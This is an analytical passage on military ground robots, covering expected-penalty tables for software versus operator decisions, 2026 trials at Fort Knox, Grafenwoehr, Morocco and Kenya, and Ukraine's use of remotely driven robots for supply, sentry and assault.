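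Software can also save the operator's attention for the cases where it is most useful. Kaza and colleagues compared the expected penalty for leaving a decision to the software with that for giving it to a person. In their second experiment, the penalty was 8 points for calling a harmless object hostile and 12 for missing a hostile one. The table applies those penalties to three objects, assuming the operator follows the decision tree perfectly.

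| Software's estimate that the object is hostile | Expected cost if the software decides | Expected cost if the operator decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 0.16 | 1.54 |

If the chance that an object is hostile is 50%, for example, the software's lower-penalty choice is to call it hostile, which loses 8 points half the time, or 4 on average. The operator's judgment helps most at 50% and not at all at the extremes. With 14 volunteers, selecting cases by how much the operator's judgment would help led to clearly lower penalties than selecting them at random.

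An army can't simply copy this method for weapons, because in the last row the software would declare an object hostile without asking anyone, which an approval rule is meant to prevent. But the software could use such a calculation to discard the least likely reports or to decide which ones the operator sees first.

Limits on where and when robots may search have less experimental support, but in the example they would sharply reduce wrong approvals. If a commander can confine the mission to a tenth of the area, containing 100 objects, including all five targets, the software raises an average of 1.9 false alarms. The operator approves an average of about 0.4 false alarms per mission, and the share of approvals that are wrong falls from 48% to 8%. This works only if the commander is right about where the targets are.

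A time limit restricts how old the commander's information can be when the robots attack. A commander who checks at 10:00 that a road is empty might allow attacks there for 20 minutes, after which the robots would need new permission. But an enemy gun that arrives at 10:21 can fire until somebody checks the road again.

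## Ground robots in later tests and in the war in Ukraine

In autumn 2026 American and British troops also tried ground robots in Morocco, Germany and Kenya, which laid sensors, launched attack drones and scouted. The organisers published almost no figures on how well the robots worked. Ukraine has far more experience because its army sends ground robots to the front every day, but a person usually steers them remotely.

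| Test | Vehicles | Task | Human role | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Knox, 15 October | Four RACER vehicles | Search for mock targets | An operator approved the attack | One simulated strike at about 300 yards |
| Morocco, October | FireAnt, a small four-wheeled robot | Lay sensors that detect drones | Unclear; the Army used the word "semi-autonomous" | The robot laid sensors; no scores |
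| Grafenwoehr, 12 November | Two R3NEGADE vehicles | Launch attack drones; carry a missile | Unclear for the drone strike | The drones hit a target |
| Kenya, reported in November | Two GEREON vehicles | Find targets for a British network; watch a supply route | Unclear | "Ten times faster", according to the maker |

### What "autonomously" meant at Grafenwoehr

During a live-fire demonstration at Grafenwoehr, a US Army training area in Germany, drones took off from a launcher on an R3NEGADE ground vehicle and struck a target "autonomously", according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026). In a separate strike, soldiers from the 173rd Airborne Brigade flew a drone by hand, using video from its camera. The contrast suggests that "autonomously" meant at least that nobody steered the launched drones onto the target.

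It is unclear who chose that target. A soldier may have typed in its coordinates before launch, which would make the drones about as autonomous as a guided missile. A soldier may instead have marked it on a picture and let the drones follow it. Or the drones may have searched an area and attacked whatever matched a stored description. The drones would be autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 only in the last case, but all three cases could look the same to a spectator at the range.

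The order of events makes a free search less likely. Before the strike, another drone dropped smoke on the target, so somebody already knew where it was. Smoke also makes it harder for an ordinary camera to recognise anything. Coordinates entered by a person would fit the description well, though the smoke may have cleared or the attacking drones may have carried infrared cameras.

Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, describes "coordinated drone strikes", but the coordination could have been as simple as dropping the smoke before launching the other drones. A swarm like those in DARPA's OFFSET programme also divides up the work among its members, and Defence Industry Europe's account doesn't show that these drones did so. It also doesn't give the number of drones, so the hit could have come from one of two drones or one of ten.

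In the demonstration, real drones launched from a real ground vehicle and reached a target, a part of the attack that was only simulated at Fort Knox. But there is no mention of the vehicle searching for an enemy or driving itself. A second R3NEGADE carried a Javelin anti-tank missile on a remotely operated mount. So neither the Fort Knox test nor the Grafenwoehr demonstration showed one system driving, searching, reporting and striking with a live weapon.

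The Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons, ran the event with US Army Europe and Africa and the 7th Army Training Command. Unlike DARPA, they wanted to find out whether commercial technology combined with existing weapons could be cheap enough for more units. Troy Brannon, who led the event, asked for "scalable, cheap, affordable, lethal options". The Army also wants to store drones and ground robots in containers, so that commanders can place them in advance and deploy them remotely. These containers would suit ambushes better than scouting, and their usefulness depends on somebody else finding the enemy.

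Grafenwoehr is in EUCOM's region, but Defence Industry Europe doesn't link the event to EUCOM's request for the Fort Knox experiment. The Army had other reasons to test robots in Germany. DVIDS's *2CR Tests Cutting Edge Robotic Tech During xTech|Edge* describes an earlier competition there that included a category for ground robots that cross terrain to "detect, disrupt, and defeat an enemy position".

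### Laying sensors in Morocco

The robot in Morocco left its sensors behind instead of searching with them. The Army held the event, NANO ACE II, with Moroccan forces at a training area in Tan-Tan. *FireAnt Mini Uncrewed Ground Vehicles Deploy Drone Detection Sensors* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a FireAnt with two sets of rails, each holding three small sensors that slid off and came to rest on short legs. The sensors probably detect drones by sound or radio signals, though the Army hasn't explained which.

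A FireAnt can drop its sensors and leave, while the scout at Fort Knox had to stay and look. Sensors that only listen give an enemy no signal to trace, and losing a sensor costs less than losing a vehicle. But the sensors can't move to get a better view, so they are more useful for raising an alarm than for identifying its cause. Trevithick suggests using their reports to direct more capable sensors, which could then track and classify the drone.

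The Army required developers to check whether their systems could "operate independently on unimproved terrain" and survive electronic warfare, which includes jamming. These criteria would have been useful at Fort Knox too. Tan-Tan suits such a test because there is little other radio and air traffic for a jammer to disrupt. The Army's release, as Trevithick quotes it, doesn't identify which systems met the criteria. "Semi-autonomous" is also ambiguous here. The definition in Directive 3000.09 doesn't fit a robot that lays sensors and has no target, so the Army probably meant that people did some of the driving or planning.

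The same FireAnt can carry explosives and destroy itself in an attack. Its maker, Swarmbotics AI, has published a picture of a group armed this way. FireAnts can also operate in semi-autonomous swarms. Another FireAnt appeared at Fort Hood with what looked like a different type of sensor, made to locate and track radio sources on the ground. The Army could therefore use one FireAnt to help find an enemy and another to attack, with a person or a program passing the target from the first to the second.

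### What was ten times faster in Kenya?

The British exercise in Kenya, Haraka Storm, was the closest in purpose to the Fort Knox test. ARX Robotics sent two of its GEREON vehicles to work with soldiers from the British Army's 4 Brigade. The vehicles identified targets and sent the information to ASGARD, the army's AI-supported targeting network (West, 2026, *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network*). ARX said that this made it ten times faster to go from sensing a target to striking it.

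A week later, the headline *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026) stated ARX's claim as fact, without naming the company. *ARX Robotics links UGV to British Army’s ASGARD targeting network* (Singsit, 2026) also attributes the connection between robot and network to the company. The three articles therefore provide little more support for the claim than one would.

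ARX does not appear to have published what it compared. It may have timed the robots and ASGARD against soldiers who reported by voice radio and plotted targets by hand. In that case, much of the improvement could have come from the network, and a soldier with a tablet might have achieved nearly the same improvement. To isolate the robots' contribution, a test would use ASGARD both times, once with reports from GEREONs and once with reports from human scouts.

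The result also depends on when timing started and stopped. Suppose a report takes 20 minutes to pass through several headquarters, a commander takes five minutes to decide, and a weapon takes five to arrive. Making the report instant would cut the total from 30 minutes to 10. Reaching three minutes would also require a faster decision and a weapon that arrives sooner.

| | Old process | Instant reports | Ten times faster overall |
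|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on the report | 20 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Deciding | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes for both |
| Weapon's arrival | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | |
| Total | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |

If passing on reports took up more than 90% of the old process, a good network could still make the process ten times faster by removing nearly all of that delay, without anyone working faster. ARX may also have stopped timing when the target appeared on a commander's screen. But if the gain came partly from quicker decisions, the army would need to know whether they were as good as the slower ones. West gives no count of correct and false targets.

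ARX's other claims involve simpler jobs. It said the system showed in Estonia earlier in 2026 that it could work up to 20 kilometres ahead of troops, farther than DARPA's 12 to 15 kilometres for human scouts. That distance doesn't show whether software or a person did the driving. In Kenya, an infantry battalion also used a GEREON as a remote sentry over a supply route. This job suits a robot because it involves hours of watching one place and hardly any driving.

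4 Brigade is due to deploy to NATO's eastern flank in April 2027. Its commander, Brigadier Tom Robinson, described the equipment as "proven on the battlefield in Ukraine", and ARX says it operates the largest fleet of Western-built ground robots there. Use in Ukraine is reasonable evidence that the vehicle can survive mud, cold and rough handling, but it can't be evidence for the connection to ASGARD, because ARX says no ground robot had made that connection before Kenya.

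### Trials with no published result

The Pentagon planned a larger comparison, GroundBreaker 1, for mid-October at Camp Grafton, North Dakota. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) describes it as a joint demonstration in which companies would bring complete robots and service members would operate some of them in realistic field conditions. No public report of the event appears to have been published by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place as planned, or at all.

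The plan listed jobs the Pentagon wanted robots to do, including reconnaissance, carrying supplies, clearing explosives, search and rescue, guarding a perimeter and evacuating casualties. It did not list attacking an enemy, although an entry for "other support" left room for more jobs. Companies that did well could be invited to propose a prototype contract. The Pentagon also wanted to add ground robots to an online marketplace for uncrewed systems, whose ground section was still under construction in August.

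Harper notes that the Pentagon has found it harder to bring in ground robots than aircraft or boats, partly because of rough terrain and obstacles. The notice for the event asked for robots that avoid obstacles by themselves and for software that works on different hardware. DARPA claims both for RACER, but there are no results to compare with RACER's.

DARPA planned to follow the Fort Knox test with a trial in December 2026 to collect soldiers' views of the system. As of 5 December, it does not appear to have announced that the trial had happened. Soldiers could say whether one person can keep up with reports from four vehicles and whether the pictures are good enough to judge a target, but they would not know how many targets the software had missed.

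*US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reports further experiments with supply robots, planned for Camp Ripley, Minnesota. Cold is a serious challenge for electric robots because batteries deliver less energy at low temperatures.

### What Ukraine uses ground robots for

Harper notes that both sides in the war use ground robots for a variety of missions. Ukraine's army uses them most often to carry ammunition, food and water to the front and to bring wounded soldiers back. Small attack drones hunt for vehicles many kilometres behind the front line, so an ordinary supply run by truck can be fatal for the driver. Other robots lay mines, carry explosives into enemy positions or are armed with machine guns.

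Ukraine's defence ministry planned to supply about 15,000 ground robots in 2025. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, or about 240 a day. At that rate robots had become routine equipment, but the figure doesn't measure how many missions succeeded, and it may count a short trip to deliver water the same as an attack.

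The main uses in Ukraine match the jobs for which the US Army was choosing companies in summer 2026. They provide much less support for the idea behind the Fort Knox test, a ground robot that finds the enemy with its own software. Ukrainian units have less reason to send a ground robot to look for the enemy because they already have large numbers of aerial drones, which see farther, move faster and don't get stuck. Ground robots are better suited to supply and guard duty because they can carry heavier loads and wait for days without using much power.

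### Losses, radio links and mud

No reliable public figure exists for the share of ground robots Ukraine loses, but individual cases suggest it can be very high on the most dangerous routes. In November 2025 a Ukrainian medical battalion said an armoured robot had rescued a wounded soldier trapped behind Russian lines for 33 days. Six earlier attempts had failed, and the robot that succeeded had hit a mine on the way.

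High losses push armies towards cheap robots, as a hypothetical example shows. If a robot has a 20% chance of being destroyed on each trip, it will complete four trips on average before it is lost. A robot costing $20,000 then costs $5,000 per completed trip. A robot costing $650,000, the price limit the US Army set in 2025 for a cheaper combat robot, would cost $162,500 per completed trip. Better sensors and driving software are worth buying only if they reduce losses enough to cover their cost, or if they let a robot do something a cheap one can't.

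Most Ukrainian ground robots have little driving software of the kind RACER developed. A person usually steers them using video from their cameras, sometimes from many kilometres away. Some robots can follow a set of map points or drive back along their route if they lose contact, but this is far simpler than choosing a route through unfamiliar woods.

A remotely driven robot's radio link is a weak point even without jamming. Over smooth ground, two antennas can be at most about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres apart and remain in radio view of each other, where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. With one antenna on a robot at 1 metre and another on a 10-metre mast, the limit is about 17 kilometres. Hills and trees can reduce it to a fraction of that. Replacing the mast with a relay drone at 100 metres extends the limit to about 45 kilometres and lets the signal pass over many of the obstacles,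 but the enemy may shoot down the drone.

Ukrainian units also connect robots through Starlink satellite terminals, which point at the sky and are harder to jam from the ground. Some robots instead trail a thin optical fibre, which is immune to jamming but can snag on a tree or break under a vehicle. If every link fails, a robot without self-driving software stops, often in view of enemy drones.

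This is the best argument from the war for RACER's approach. A robot that could drive itself for the last few kilometres would need its operator only at the start and when a decision had to be made. It would also have to navigate without reliable satellite positioning, which both armies jam widely. But an armed scout would still need its link to report what it finds and get permission to attack, whereas a supply robot could deliver its ammunition without one.

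Mud can stop even robots that resist jamming. In spring and autumn, unpaved ground in much of Ukraine turns soft enough to trap trucks. Tracks spread a robot's weight better than wheels, but they clog with mud and can come off. A stuck robot has no crew to push it out, so either a second robot must free it or a person must walk into the danger it was meant to spare them. Soft ground also drains the battery faster, so a route that a robot could easily complete in July may be too long in November.

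### Attacks without infantry

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and aerial drones. In July 2025 the Third Assault Brigade claimed it had taken prisoners in a similar attack. By its account, drones and robots carrying explosives struck a fortified position in the Kharkiv region. After one robot exploded and another approached, the surviving Russian soldiers surrendered, and aerial drones led them to Ukrainian lines. Zelensky said in April 2026 that uncrewed systems had captured a position by themselves, possibly referring to the same operation.

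Brigades publish their successes, so these reports can't show how often such attacks work. Some attacks have failed. In spring 2024 Russia sent ground robots armed with grenade launchers into an attack near Berdychi, in the Donetsk region, and Ukrainian drones destroyed them.

In the attack "without infantry", people rather than software chose the position, steered the robots and decided when to set off the explosives. This division of labour was almost the opposite of the one at Fort Knox. A Ukrainian assault with ten remotely driven machines may occupy ten or more operators, though they work from a shelter rather than a trench under fire.

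The surrender in July 2025 shows what those operators contribute. The law of war protected the Russian soldiers as soon as they clearly gave up, although they were in the same place and wore the same uniforms as a minute earlier. Someone watching the video understood this and didn't set off the second robot. A detector trained to put a box around soldiers would have put the same box around them before and after they surrendered.

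Ukraine's Third Army Corps said in early 2026 that a remotely controlled robot with a heavy machine gun had held a captured position for 45 days. The robot had to leave about every two days for maintenance and ammunition, and each trip gave enemy drones another chance to find it.
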